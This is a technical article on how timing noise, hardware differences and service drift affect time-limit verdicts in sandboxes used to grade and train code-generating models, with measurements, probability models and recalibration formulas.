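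An idle core can also delay a program, because it may run at a low frequency to save power and need time to speed up when the program arrives. When Mareš left power management on in one of his machines, part of the variation in running times was the same size for short and long runs, which he attributed to cores gaining speed. He recommends turning most power management off on grading machines.

It is hard to tell afterwards which of these effects changed a particular result. *Pitfalls of benchmarking on modern systems* (Marr, 2026) describes two runs of the same benchmark with the same setup, in which the second run was clearly faster from its third iteration on. Possible explanations include a different placement in physical memory, a different type of core (many processors combine fast and slow ones), and a lower clock speed in the slower run to prevent overheating.

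### What pinning a program to a core changes

Pinning means restricting a program to a chosen core or set of cores. It stops the kernel from moving the program elsewhere, so the program keeps more of its data in that core's cache. It doesn't keep other programs off the core, and two programs pinned to the same core will take turns there even if other cores are idle. To prevent this, the operator must also reserve the core for a single program.

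| Cause of delay | Which clock shows it | Effect of pinning to a reserved core |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns on a core | Mainly wall-clock time | Removes it |
| CPU quota | Mainly wall-clock time | Leaves it |
| Busy second hardware thread on the same core | Both | Leaves it, unless the operator reserves that thread too |
| Shared cache and memory bandwidth | Both | Leaves it |
| Memory attached to another processor | Both | Removes it only if the program's memory is local too |
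| Changes in clock frequency | Both | Leaves them |

When Mareš ran one submission at a time, giving it priority over all other user processes lowered the average time but made the times more variable. Pinning it to a core as well reduced that variation, but the times still varied more than under the kernel's default settings. Because he tested pinning only together with the higher priority, the experiment doesn't show what pinning does alone. For several submissions in parallel, he concluded that assigning them to cores or processors by hand helped somewhat.

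### A reserved core with busy neighbours

Pavel Tykvin, a developer of the contest platform Yandex.Contest, tested how much a program's running time still varies on a reserved core. In *How do I make the code execute in the same amount of time?*, he describes timing a program that finds prime numbers up to 500 million and stores them in an array of about 2 gigabytes, far too large for any cache on the test machine. He ran it 20 times in each setup on an Intel i7-8750H processor. Each new setup kept the earlier changes and added one or two more.

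| Change to the setup | Slowest run minus fastest run |
|---|---|
| None | 2,230 ms |
| Hyperthreading off, program on a reserved core | 375 ms |
| Heavy load on the other cores | 1,354 ms |
| Turbo Boost and SpeedStep off | 252 ms |
| Program tied to one memory node | 48 ms |

Running programs on the other cores widened the gap between the fastest and slowest runs by about a second, even though those programs couldn't use the reserved core. The times include only user CPU time, so time spent waiting for the core can't explain the difference.

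Some runs became faster once the neighbours were busy, which Tykvin attributes to Turbo Boost raising the frequency under load. He then switched off Turbo Boost and SpeedStep, another Intel feature that varies the frequency. The gap shrank from 1,354 to 252 milliseconds with the neighbours still busy, so changes in frequency probably caused most of it. Switching the features off also seems to have made the program about 25% slower on average, as expected when a processor can no longer exceed its base frequency.

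The last step is harder to interpret. Tykvin attributes the improvement to NUMA, but the i7-8750H is a laptop processor that is normally the only one in its machine, with a single memory node. The gap between the fastest and slowest of 20 runs also depends on only those two runs, so one unusual run can change it a lot. By the end, the gap was 48 milliseconds, about 0.5% of the program's average run time of about 10 seconds.

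Reserving a core completely is difficult. Linux's isolcpus setting keeps ordinary programs off chosen cores, but Tykvin found that some system threads could still run there, so Yandex uses a modified kernel for its contests.

### Contention on the training machines

To test the effect of load, Chambon and colleagues ran the same 724 timing jobs in their local sandbox with no added load, then with background work equal to 50%, 100% and 200% of the machine's processor capacity.

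| Added load | Jobs that did not complete | Share of 724 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 294 | 41% |
| 50% | 485 | 67% |
| 100% | 531 | 73% |
| 200% | 613 | 85% |

The number of incomplete jobs clearly rose with load, but it doesn't give a rate of timeouts because it combines very slow runs, programs that ran out of memory, and instability in the worker processes that managed the runs. The sandbox was already unreliable before the team added any load, with 41% of jobs failing. The largest increase, 191 jobs, came with the first 50% of added load. That much background work would leave half the machine's capacity free, so a shortage of cores would explain the increase only if the jobs needed more than that half.

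Programs that share a core or a cache all finish eventually, but when memory runs out, the kernel may kill one of them. Slowdowns and memory shortages can reinforce each other, because slower programs keep their memory for longer, so more of them are in memory at once.

Memory shortages also stopped most of the team's attempts to train with the local sandbox. The team started eight training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each planned for 5,000 steps. Only one finished, and it was the one run without the larger tests the team had added to measure speed. The other seven stopped after 160 to 1,620 steps, even though the system restarted each of them five times. The sandboxed programs were using memory on the same machines as the model and its training data structures, and the kernel killed processes when memory ran out.

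The runs were also slow before these failures. Individual tests had seemed faster in the local sandbox than on the remote service, but training with the larger tests was four to eight times slower overall. Preparing the data for one step took up to 355 seconds, compared with less than 10 in the corresponding runs on the remote service. Chambon and colleagues say that running fewer programs at once or adding processors and memory would probably have prevented some of the crashes but reduced throughput.

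### Rerunning unchanged programs

Chambon and colleagues also measured how much local times vary when the program and its tests stay the same. They made 425 reruns across 23 problems, outside of training. In each rerun, they ranked the program's time on each speed test among the times of human solutions, from 0% for the fastest to 100% for the slowest, and averaged the ranks over the problem's speed tests. The gap between a problem's best and worst average ranks was 41 percentage points on average and 74 in the worst case. The same program could therefore seem faster than most human solutions in one rerun and slower than most in another.

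Typical changes were smaller: the standard deviation of the average rank within a problem was about 11 percentage points. With roughly 18 reruns per problem, random scatter of that size would produce a gap of about 40 points between the best and worst, so the 41-point gap can occur without any exceptionally bad runs.

If many human solutions take almost equally long, a difference of a few milliseconds can change a program's rank a lot. The reruns are strong evidence against using local times to rank programs by speed, but they don't show how often a program would cross a fixed limit of several seconds.

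The tests that took longest also varied between reruns. For each rerun, the team compared the human solutions' typical time on each test with stored times from earlier runs. A test that had taken longer before should usually take longer again, so a line fitted to the two sets of times should slope upwards. On 18 of the 22 problems with enough data, it sloped upwards in some reruns and downwards in others. Slowing every test by the same factor would have kept their order the same, so the delays must have affected some tests more than others.

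Changing load would have this effect, since the local sandbox runs a program's tests one after another and a busy moment may overlap with only some of them. But the reruns don't prove that contention was the only cause. Data left in memory by earlier tests could also have changed the times of later ones.

The extra variation could make a problem look better suited to speed measurements than it was. Chambon and colleagues considered a problem suitable if its running times differed enough from test to test. By that standard, 81.1% of problems qualified with local times, but only 48.2% with times from the remote service. The standard measures spread relative to the median time, so a difference in machine speed alone would barely change the result. Much of the extra spread in the local times was therefore probably noise.

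## When a timing error changes the verdict

Timing noise may change how programs rank by speed without changing an ordinary reward. A program usually only has to finish within the time limit, so a timing error matters only when it moves the measured time across that limit.

Chambon and colleagues use a simple model of the time a sandbox records. For a program whose true time on a test is $t$, the recorded time is

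$$t_{\text{obs}} = t\,(1 + \epsilon_{\text{mult}}) + \epsilon_{\text{add}} .$$

The true time is how long the program would take in the same environment without random disturbances. Multiplicative noise, $\epsilon_{\text{mult}}$, is a slowdown proportional to the program's running time, as when a processor lowers its clock frequency. Additive noise, $\epsilon_{\text{add}}$, is a delay that doesn't depend on running time, such as a wait for a processor core. A 50-millisecond delay lengthens a 0.1-second run by 50% but a 2-second run by only 2.5%, whereas a proportional slowdown lengthens both by the same percentage.

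### How close to the limit is too close

With a limit $L$, the program times out when $t_{\text{obs}} > L$. Without additive noise, this happens when $\epsilon_{\text{mult}}$ exceeds $L/t - 1$, the proportional slowdown the program can absorb. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a timeout on one test is

$$f = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{L/t - 1}{\sigma}\right),$$

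where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

A program that truly needs 1.8 seconds under a 2-second limit times out if it is slowed by more than 11.1%. If $\sigma$ is 8%, that is 1.39 standard deviations, and the noise exceeds it in 8.2% of runs. A program that needs 0.5 seconds would have to take four times as long as usual to reach the limit, a slowdown of 37.5 standard deviations, which normally distributed noise never produces in practice. At this noise level, a correct program has more than a 1% chance of a false timeout on one test only if it needs more than about 1.69 seconds.

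The 8% is illustrative, but it is close to what Chambon and colleagues measured. They ran the same programs about 20 times on their remote service, and the standard deviation of the run time averaged 9.1% of its mean. But half of those runs took less than about 0.11 seconds, and the standard deviation was typically 10 to 12 milliseconds. If that noise is mostly additive, a 1.8-second run on the same service would vary by less than 1% and almost never reach 2 seconds. On a crowded machine, the noise may be higher than 8%.

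Few programs may lie close to a generous limit. Chambon and colleagues timed programs that a 7-billion-parameter model had written for LiveCodeBench, then applied different limits to the recorded times. The share of programs that passed was 44.2% with a 10-second limit, 42.0% with 2 seconds and 40.1% with 1 second. So only about 2% of the programs had their slowest test between 1 and 2 seconds, and only the slower ones of these would be close to a 2-second limit. Lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds reduced the share from 34.4% to 30.6%, so a limit in that range has about twice as many programs just below it.

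Larger tests also leave some correct programs with less time to spare before the limit. In DMC-Optim's training set, 6.9% of the tests added to measure speed take longer than a second, compared with 0.4% of the original tests.

#### Long stalls

A long stall can make any program time out. If a sandbox with a 2-second wall-clock limit freezes for 2 seconds, a program that needs 0.5 seconds finishes after 2.5 seconds and fails, just as one that needs 1.8 seconds does. Under a normal distribution, such stalls have a probability of practically zero, so their frequency has to be measured.

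Measurements also give reasons to distrust the normal curve in general. Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, timed four small programs in the language Julia. Even averages over 10,000 measurements did not follow a normal curve. Some jumped between two levels, and some drifted upwards. They also note that timings often have heavy tails, meaning extreme delays are much more common than a normal curve predicts.

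If a program's running time jumps between two levels, its standard deviation can be a poor guide to its risk of exceeding a time limit. Suppose it takes 1.75 seconds in half of its runs and 2.05 in the other half. It then fails a 2-second limit half the time, but the formula gives only about 25% for its average of 1.9 seconds and standard deviation of 7.9%.

### The slowest test decides

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a program with $n$ tests passes only if

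$$\max_{i = 1, \dots, n} t_{\text{obs},i} \le L .$$

Its slowest recorded time decides the verdict. If each test has the same chance $f$ of timing out, and the noise on each is independent of the others, the program meets the limit on all of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of at least one timeout is therefore

$$1 - (1 - f)^n .$$

For the 1.8-second program, running three tests instead of one raises the chance of a false timeout from 8% to 23%, and running ten raises it to 58%. The table gives the chance of a timeout for other running times, with the same 2-second limit and 8% noise.

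| True time on each test | 1 test | 3 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.6 s | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1.7 s | 1.4% | 4.1% | 13% |
| 1.8 s | 8.2% | 23% | 58% |
| 1.9 s | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| 2.2 s | 87% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |

The timeout rate jumps to 58% because, although the program needs only 1.8 seconds on each test, the slowest of ten runs takes 2.02 seconds on average, which is over the limit.

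Only tests near the limit count towards $n$. If the program needs 1.8 seconds on one test and 0.3 seconds on fourteen others, its chance of a false timeout is still 8%. If it needs 1.8 seconds on all fifteen, the chance is 73%. Contest organisers often include several tests of the maximum size, so a borderline solution may be close to the limit on more than one. That would fit the Codeforces program that timed out in three of its four submissions, on a different test each time.

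#### Rare failures

The same formula applies to failures unrelated to a program's speed. Chambon and colleagues use it for tests on which the remote service returns no usable result. If this happens on 0.1% of tests, a correct program has a 3.0% chance of at least one such failure with 30 tests and a 13.9% chance with 150. If it happens on 2% of tests, the chance with 30 tests is 45.5%.

These percentages are calculations about infrastructure failures, not measured rates of false timeouts. The team's system first retries a failed test on the remote service and can then run it in the local sandbox. For correctness tests, it keeps the local verdict, so a correct program can still earn its reward. With 150 tests and a 0.1% failure rate, a system that counted every missing result as a timeout would reject about one in seven correct programs.

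Long stalls accumulate in the same way. With 150 tests per program, long stalls must affect fewer than about one test in 15,000 to keep the share of correct programs they push over the limit below 1%. A sandbox check with a few thousand runs might therefore record no long stalls even when they are common enough to matter.

### Noise that several tests share

The tests of one program often run within a few seconds of each other, on the same machine and under the same load, so their delays are unlikely to be fully independent. In the extreme case, every test is slowed by the same amount. The 1.8-second program then either meets the limit on all its tests or misses it on all of them, and its chance of a false timeout stays at 8% with one, three or ten tests.

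When tests share only part of their timing noise, the chance of a false timeout falls between those for fully shared and independent noise. If half of the variance comes from a slowdown common to all tests and half is specific to each test, the chance is about 18% with three tests and 35% with ten, compared with 23% and 58% for independent noise.

Neither extreme fits the evidence well. The order of the tests changed across the local reruns by Chambon and colleagues, which is evidence against a single slowdown shared by all of them. On the remote service, however, failures clearly clustered. Over 13 training runs, after the first 1,000 steps, the system fell back on the local sandbox for an average of 0.13% of rollouts with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.21% with a 32-billion-parameter one. In four short bursts, the share peaked at between 18% and 42%.

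When failures cluster, the same average failure rate affects fewer programs than the formula predicts, because several failures fall on the same program. But many programs also fail at the same time. A busy minute on a shared machine can slow every rollout running at the time, including several answers to the same problem. A few batches can therefore contain many wrong verdicts even when the average over the whole training run looks harmless.

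### Why false timeouts outnumber false acceptances

A normal distribution makes fast and slow errors equally likely, but most disturbances only make a program slower. Chen and Revels model a program as a fixed sequence of instructions with a possible delay after each one. Let $t_0$ be the time the instructions need by themselves. If delays of kind $j$ last $\tau_j$ and occur $X_j$ times during the run, the total is

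$$t_{\text{obs}} = t_0 + \sum_j X_j \tau_j \;\ge\; t_0 .$$

Competing programs can add to the sum but can't make the instructions finish sooner than $t_0$. The main exception is that the processor's clock frequency can rise as well as fall. Chen and Revels exclude this case by assuming that the operator has chosen power settings for maximum performance.

If $t_0$ counts as the true time, every error is a delay and noise can only cause false timeouts. But a run can be too fast if it is compared with the original judge, which has delays of its own. A program that normally takes 2.05 seconds there may finish in 1.98 seconds on a quiet machine and be falsely accepted. These speedups are limited because no run can take less than $t_0$, while a delay can be as long as the sandbox allows.

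Requiring a program to pass every test shifts the errors further towards false timeouts. With 8% noise, a program that truly needs 2.2 seconds has a 13% chance of meeting the 2-second limit on one test. If it needs 2.2 seconds on three tests and the noise is independent, its chance of passing all three falls to 0.2%. But a correct solution just under the limit fails if noise pushes it over on even one test. Adding more large tests therefore makes false acceptances rarer and false timeouts more common.

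When all of a slow program's tests share the same noise, a single quiet period helps it on every test, so its chance of a false acceptance stays at 13%. False acceptances can also become common when the training machine is faster than the original judge, because every run is then shorter.

### Finding the faster of two programs

Chambon and colleagues used their noise model in a simulation to see how well a time limit identifies the faster of two correct programs. In each trial, program A is truly about 20% slower than program B on average. The gap varies from test to test, and with the team's settings A is actually faster on roughly one test in six. The simulation adds random noise to all the running times and then applies two rules:

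- The timeout rule picks B only if B meets the limit on every test and A doesn't.
- The test-by-test rule picks the program with the shorter recorded time on more tests.

The team simulated a set of 35 short tests, with a median of about 0.1 seconds, and a set of 122 longer ones, with a median of about 2.7 seconds. The first set resembles LiveCodeBench, and the second stands in for the larger tests in DMC-Optim. For the main comparisons, they gave the timeout rule the best possible limit in hindsight, an advantage a real training system wouldn't have.

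With multiplicative noise, both rules gradually became less accurate, and the gap between them was modest. Additive noise widened the gap on the short tests. With around 100 milliseconds of noise, the timeout rule's accuracy could fall to about 55%, barely better than the 50% from guessing, while the test-by-test rule stayed clearly above chance. On the longer tests, both rules remained usable over a much wider range of noise.

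#### Why the timeout rule fails on short tests

The timeout rule can distinguish the programs only if the limit falls between their slowest recorded times. In the set of 35 short tests, the slowest usually takes around 0.3 seconds, so a 20% gap is about 60 milliseconds. Additive noise of 100 milliseconds per test easily hides that gap. Each program's slowest recorded time then depends largely on which test had a long delay, and often both programs stay within the limit or both exceed it.

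The test-by-test rule is also unreliable on individual short tests, where the typical gap is only 20 milliseconds. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, B has the shorter time on only about 56% of them. But B needs only a majority of the 35 tests, and by a rough calculation it gets that majority in about three trials out of four, because delays to A on some tests offset delays to B on others. Such offsetting is impossible under the timeout rule, where one delayed test is enough to fail a program. For the same reason, adding short tests helped the test-by-test rule more than the timeout rule.

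On a typical test in the longer set, the programs' running times differ by more than half a second, so a delay of 100 milliseconds rarely changes which is faster. But the simulated tests are much slower than most real ones. Half of the larger tests in DMC-Optim's training set take less than 0.1 seconds, and Chambon and colleagues calculate that 100 milliseconds would exceed the whole recorded time in 46.3% of runs on that dataset and 68.8% on LiveCodeBench. The simulation supports using longer tests, but it probably makes the real dataset look more resistant to noise than it is.

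Results from trained models agree with the simulation on short tests. Chambon and colleagues compared eight versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, each trained differently, on LiveCodeBench. With a limit of 0.1 seconds, all eight solved between 29.6% and 30.6% of the problems. This tight limit hid most of the speed difference between two of the versions. When the team compared total running times directly, one version trained to write fast programs beat the version with ordinary training in 73% of the comparisons that weren't draws.

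#### Fast enough is a different question

The simulation tests whether timing can identify the faster of two programs, whereas the usual reward depends on whether one program is fast enough, so an accuracy of 55% doesn't mean that 45% of ordinary timeouts are wrong. With a 2-second limit, both simulated programs would pass nearly every time on the short tests, even with 100 milliseconds of noise, because their slowest true times are only around 0.3 seconds. Both verdicts would be right, although they wouldn't show which program is faster. The 55% figure applies when someone tightens the limit until it falls between the two programs' running times.

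For programs close to the time limit, deciding whether one finishes in time can be harder than deciding which of two is faster. Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, argues that comparing two programs in the same experiment needs weaker assumptions than measuring how long either one takes. If the state of the machine multiplies both times by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change, and if it adds the same delay to both, their difference doesn't change. Melis runs each program the same number of times, in random order, so that slow periods don't systematically fall on one of them.

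Suppose two programs need 1.5 and 1.8 seconds, and the time limit is 2 seconds. If a busy machine makes both take 20% longer, they need 1.8 and 2.16 seconds. The first is still faster by the same ratio, but the second now times out instead of passing.

Averaging more runs doesn't remove an error that all of them share. Melis gives the example of room temperature, which can affect a processor's speed and may stay the same throughout an experiment. The average would then be precise but apply only to that temperature.

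Comparisons can also mislead, because a disturbance cancels out only if it affects both programs alike. Melis expects this to hold better for similar programs, such as two that split their work between computing and reading files in the same proportions. A busy machine can slow memory-heavy programs more than others. If it stays busy throughout the experiment, even unlimited measurements can't separate that effect from a real difference between the programs.

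An ordinary time limit doesn't provide even this partial protection. The limit is a fixed number of seconds, which the contest organisers may have chosen years earlier on another machine, so a slowdown in the sandbox raises the measured time but not the limit.

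## Time limits applied on different hardware

A program that times out because of a random delay may pass when rerun, but a difference in hardware affects every run in the same way. If a program is 25% slower on the training machine than on the original judge (the contest system for which the setters chose the limit), rerunning it will not remove the slowdown.

### How setters choose a limit

Contest problem setters usually write several solutions, some correct and some slower ones that they want the time limit to reject. They time them all on the judge and pick a limit between the two groups. If the slowest correct solution needs 0.7 seconds and the fastest unwanted one needs 9, a limit of 2 seconds leaves plenty of room on both sides.

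A time limit works as intended only on machines like the judge's. Dietrich and Kostka (2025), in *Virtual Time Measurement in Programming Contests*, list clock speed, cache sizes, chip layout and memory delays among the factors that affect how fast the same submission runs. They help run Polish contests, where their solution is to count instructions instead of seconds. They say that organisers who measure ordinary time need a uniform set of judging machines and can run only one program at a time on each if they want to keep errors within a few percent. Organisers may also have to recalculate a problem's limit when they replace the machines or move the problem to another platform.

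A dataset that copies only "2 seconds" from a problem's web page omits which machine the judge used, which programming language the setters had in mind, and whether the limit applied to CPU time or wall-clock time. It also omits the running times of the setters' own solutions, which would show how much slack the limit had.

### A 2-second limit on a faster and a slower machine

Suppose the training machine runs programs $r$ times as fast as the original judge. Then

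$$T_{\text{train}} = \frac{T_{\text{judge}}}{r},$$

and applying the limit $L$ on the training machine has the same effect as applying $rL$ on the judge.

| Speed relative to the judge | Equivalent limit on the judge | Program that needs 1.7 s on the judge | Program that needs 3.0 s on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 s | 2.1 s: false timeout | 3.8 s: timeout |
| 1.0 | 2.0 s | 1.7 s: accepted | 3.0 s: timeout |
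| 1.6 | 3.2 s | 1.1 s: accepted | 1.9 s: false acceptance |

Let $t_{\text{correct}}$ be the judge's time for the slowest solution the setters wanted to accept, and $t_{\text{slow}}$ its time for the fastest one they wanted to reject. A copied limit still separates the two if

$$\frac{t_{\text{correct}}}{L} \le r < \frac{t_{\text{slow}}}{L}.$$

If the intended algorithm takes 0.7 seconds on the judge and the unwanted one takes 9, a copied limit still separates them on any machine between 0.35 and 4.5 times the judge's speed. If they take 1.7 and 3.0 seconds, the range shrinks to between 0.85 and 1.5 times, and the other two machines in the table fall outside it. Copied limits are therefore fairly safe when the unwanted algorithm is a hundred times slower, but unreliable when it is only twice as slow.

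Changing the programming language can affect running time more than changing the machine. Problem setters often choose limits with C++ in mind, and a Python version of the same algorithm may be tens of times slower. If the Python program exceeds a 2-second limit in training, the timeout is false only if the original judge would have accepted the program, for instance because the contest gave Python programs extra time.

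### Why one speed ratio isn't enough

Dividing the time limit by a single measure of how much faster the training machine is than the judge can give the wrong limit, because the speedup depends on what a program does. Suppose the training machine does arithmetic 1.6 times as fast as the judge and fetches data from main memory at the same speed, but reads input at only 0.8 times the speed because its sandbox slows down system calls. A program that takes 1.9 seconds on the judge would then take about 1.2 seconds if it spends its time almost entirely on arithmetic, 1.9 seconds if on fetching data from memory, and 2.4 seconds if on reading input.

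| Program | Arithmetic | Memory | Input | Total on the judge | Total on the training machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly arithmetic | 1.7 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 1.9 s | 1.29 s |
| Mostly memory | 0.3 s | 1.5 s | 0.1 s | 1.9 s | 1.81 s |
| Mostly input | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 2.16 s |

On a purely arithmetic benchmark, the machines' speeds differ by a ratio of 1.6. Dividing the limit by this ratio lowers it from 2 seconds to 1.25, and all three programs then time out, although the judge would accept them. If the limit stays at 2 seconds, only the program that mostly reads input times out, but an arithmetic program that needs 2.8 seconds on the judge passes.

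Adjusting a time limit for clock frequency alone isn't enough to correct for hardware differences. Dietrich and Kostka found that the same instruction can take a different number of clock cycles on different processors, even ones from the same manufacturer.

### What datasets and sandboxes do with the limits

A training team that inherits a contest's limit has roughly four choices.

| What the team does | When it works |
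|---|---|
| Copies the limit | The machines are about equally fast, or the limit has a lot of slack |
| Multiplies it by a factor | One speed ratio fits nearly all programs |
| Replaces all limits with a single one | Few problems need a tight limit to reject slow algorithms |
| Measures again and sets a new limit | The team has solutions that it knows should pass or fail |

*RLAX* and *Code-A1* each apply a single 10-second limit to all problems. If a problem's contest limit was 2 seconds, this accepts programs that run for up to five times the contest limit. On a machine 1.6 times as fast as the contest judge, it accepts programs that would take up to eight times the limit on the judge.

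#### New tests under an old limit

*CodeContests+* (2025) keeps the problems in DeepMind's collection of contest problems but replaces all the tests with newly generated ones. It comes in five versions, made by running each test generator between one and five times with different random seeds. Users can run the tests in SandboxFusion, a sandbox released with the dataset, or in their own, so solutions to the same problem may run on many kinds of hardware.

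New tests can make an inherited limit wrong even on the original judge, because the setters timed their solutions on the old tests. The dataset includes validators, programs that check whether each input obeys the problem's rules. But a valid input can still take a correct program longer to process than any input the setters tried.

Chambon and colleagues ran into this when they generated tests for the same collection. One problem had 17 solutions that passed all the original tests. Only two still passed after the team added its tests, mainly because the others took too long on the new inputs. The new tests did catch a wrong solution that the original ones had missed, but a model trained with them would have learned to treat most correct programs for the problem as failures. The team used cases like this to justify removing correctness tests on which too many known-correct solutions time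 out.

Chambon and colleagues use one 10-second cap on the remote service and apply any tighter limit afterwards to the recorded durations. In some of their training set-ups, the tighter limit comes from human solutions. One version keeps the fastest 80% of the human solutions to a problem and sets the limit on each test to the slowest time among them. Measuring the limit again in this way adapts it to the machine, as long as the human solutions are timed on the same machine and in the same condition as the new ones.

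#### Problems from many judges

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues use their main training set, 5,369 Codeforces problems from the Open-R1 collection, to train models to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Their sandbox receives its timeouts along with the program and tests, so it can apply any limit, including the contest's. They describe 30 seconds as a short timeout, although it is many times longer than a typical contest limit. A generous limit makes sense here because a limit chosen for C++ is a poor guide to how long a good R program should take.

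ScaleBox, the sandbox system by Zheng and colleagues, also leaves the time limits to whoever configures it. The team's training problems come from a collection that combines APPS, CodeContests, Codeforces and TACO. Some of these sources gather problems from several contest sites, so one multiplier can't correct for all the original judges. However, the team kept only Python problems that came with a reference solution, and running those solutions on the training machines would give a new starting point for each limit.

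#### Verdicts that depend on the old machine

Datasets can copy verdicts from the original judge as well as time limits. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) presents a test-generation benchmark that includes 200 rejected Codeforces submissions per problem. Each comes with the judge's reason for rejecting it, such as "Time Limit Exceeded", and the number of the test it failed. On a faster machine with the same limit, some submissions that timed out would pass, and a good set of tests would seem to have missed them.

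The same labels could help a team set a better limit. It could run accepted and timed-out submissions on its own machines, then choose the limit that best reproduces the judge's verdicts. This would not require access to the judge, but it would work only for problems with enough submissions of both kinds.

### Local times that no formula could convert

Chambon and colleagues found a large gap between the local sandbox and the remote service for all four models they tested when the time limit was 0.1 seconds.

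| Model | Solved on the remote service | Solved in the local sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, ordinary training | 0.84% | 17.91% |
| 32 billion parameters, trained for speed | 0.57% | 18.71% |
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary training | 0.28% | 14.09% |
| 7 billion parameters, trained for speed | 0.56% | 11.20% |

The local scores are 20 to 50 times higher than the remote scores. The models in each pair also swap order between the two columns, although the remote scores are so low that their order may be due to chance.

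If the local sandbox were simply faster, a formula could turn its times into remote ones. The team tried four kinds on 36,660 pairs of local and remote times for the same program and test. To check each formula, they left out one problem, fitted the formula to the others, and used it to predict the remote times for the missing problem. They scored the predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat d_i)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

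where $d_i$ is a real remote time, $\hat d_i$ the prediction and $\bar d$ the average. Perfect predictions score 1. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

| Formula for the remote time, given local time $x$ | $R^2$ on problems left out of the fit |
|---|---|
| Multiplier: $ax$ | −0.360 |
| Power law: $ax^b$ | −0.057 |
| Affine: $ax + b$ | −0.213 |
| Polynomial | −0.254 |

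All four did worse than ignoring the local time. Many programs that finished almost at once on the remote service had local times that varied widely. When local times vary that much for reasons unrelated to the program, a more flexible formula doesn't help, because the local time doesn't contain the information it needs.

The choice of conversion formula also changed how fast the generated programs seemed. The team ranked some of them by speed among human solutions, with 0% again the fastest. Their average rank was 44% when all times were measured remotely, and between 21% and 69% when local times were converted, depending on the formula. This check covered only three problems, but a spread that wide would be hard to accept even from a small sample.

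Some local times were missing. In a sample of 50 problems, the remote service returned usable times for 99.2% of combinations of program and test, and the local sandbox for 93.3%. On some problems, the local share was up to 50% lower.

Besides running on different hardware, the local sandbox started its timer later, ran a program's tests one after another in the same process, and could lose time to other work on the machine. The comparison can't separate these effects from the effect of the hardware, so the failure doesn't show that times from two different processors can never be converted.

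### How the remote service drifted

The remote service also changed. Chambon and colleagues stored the running times of human solutions when they built DMC-Optim, and wanted to compare new programs with them months later. By then, the service might have moved to other machines, taken on a different load or received a new version of the sandbox. In an early pilot on 20 problems, new times ranged from 0.96 to 1.34 times the stored ones, which was too uneven to correct with a single multiplier.

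The team then ran a larger calibration. They took 33 problems with 10,841 human solutions and 4,035 speed tests, and ran everything about 20 times. After averaging the reruns, which removed most of the random variation, they had about 1.37 million pairs of stored and new times. The best simple fit was

$$d_{\text{new}} = 0.6306\,d_{\text{stored}} + 0.053 \text{ s}.$$

Every run now took 63% of its stored time plus a fixed overhead of about 53 milliseconds. As a result, runs with a stored time below about 0.14 seconds had become slower, and longer runs had become faster.

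#### Why a multiplier failed

A multiplier either lengthens every time or shortens every time. The best one, 0.719, gave times that were much too short for short runs and too long for long runs.

| Stored time | Predicted by the affine formula | Predicted by the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 s | 0.094 s | 0.047 s |
| 0.14 s | 0.14 s | 0.10 s |
| 1 s | 0.68 s | 0.72 s |
| 5 s | 3.21 s | 3.60 s |

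The fixed overhead may also explain why the ratios varied between problems in the pilot. Under the affine formula, ratios from 0.96 to 1.34 correspond to stored times from about 0.16 down to 0.07 seconds, so the problems could have differed only in how long their tests took to run. This is a guess, because the service may have been in a different condition during the pilot.

The team again tested each formula on held-out problems, fitting it to 32 of the 33 and predicting the remaining one. Leaving out random pairs would have been an easier test, because the fit would have included other runs of the same programs. On the held-out problems, the affine formula had an $R^2$ of 0.993 and a typical error of 14 milliseconds. Although the multiplier had an $R^2$ of 0.900, its typical error was 54 milliseconds, half the median running time of 108 milliseconds. A polynomial was only 0.2 milliseconds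 more accurate than the affine formula, so the team kept the affine formula because it was simpler.

#### What the correction improved

To check whether the stored times were usable again, the team ranked new programs among human solutions twice, once with stored human times and once with fresh ones. The rank correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order, was 0.54 without a correction and 0.96 with the affine correction. The correction doesn't reorder the stored times, since a longer stored time always gives a longer corrected one. It improves the correlation by putting the stored times on the same scale as the newly measured times.

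The multiplier distorted the new programs' average rank more than leaving the stored human times uncorrected did. The average rank was 48% with fresh human times, 68% with uncorrected stored times, and 86% with the multiplier, which shortened human times on the short tests when it should have lengthened them. The affine correction gave 39%, overshooting by about nine points despite the high correlation.

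The drift would also affect an ordinary time limit. By the affine formula, a program with a stored time of 2 seconds now takes about 1.31 seconds. If the limit stays at 2 seconds, programs with stored times up to about 3.1 seconds pass. For long runs, the service had sped up about as much as if it had moved to the 1.6-times-faster machine in the earlier example, although nobody had switched services.

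#### How long a correction lasts

When the team repeated the calibration later on the same 33 problems, the multiplier was 0.6243, 1% lower than before, but the fixed cost had fallen from 53 to 38 milliseconds. This lowers the corrected time by about 2% for a stored time of 2 seconds, and by 13%, from 116 to 100 milliseconds, for a stored time of 0.1 seconds. An old correction could therefore still be accurate enough for setting a limit of several seconds but no longer accurate enough for ranking fast programs.

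The multiplier wasn't always so steady. Chambon and colleagues used two corrections from other recalibration runs, with multipliers of about 0.61 and 0.70, in a separate test of how much calibration affects scores. These corrections turn a stored time of 2 seconds into 1.25 and 1.45 seconds, a difference large enough to change the verdict on some programs that run close to the limit.

### When recalibration can work

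A formula can relate times on different machines only if each machine's times are repeatable. Remote times were repeatable enough, but local times weren't. A team can easily check repeatability by running the same programs twice on one machine. If the first set of times doesn't predict the second, it won't predict times on another machine either.

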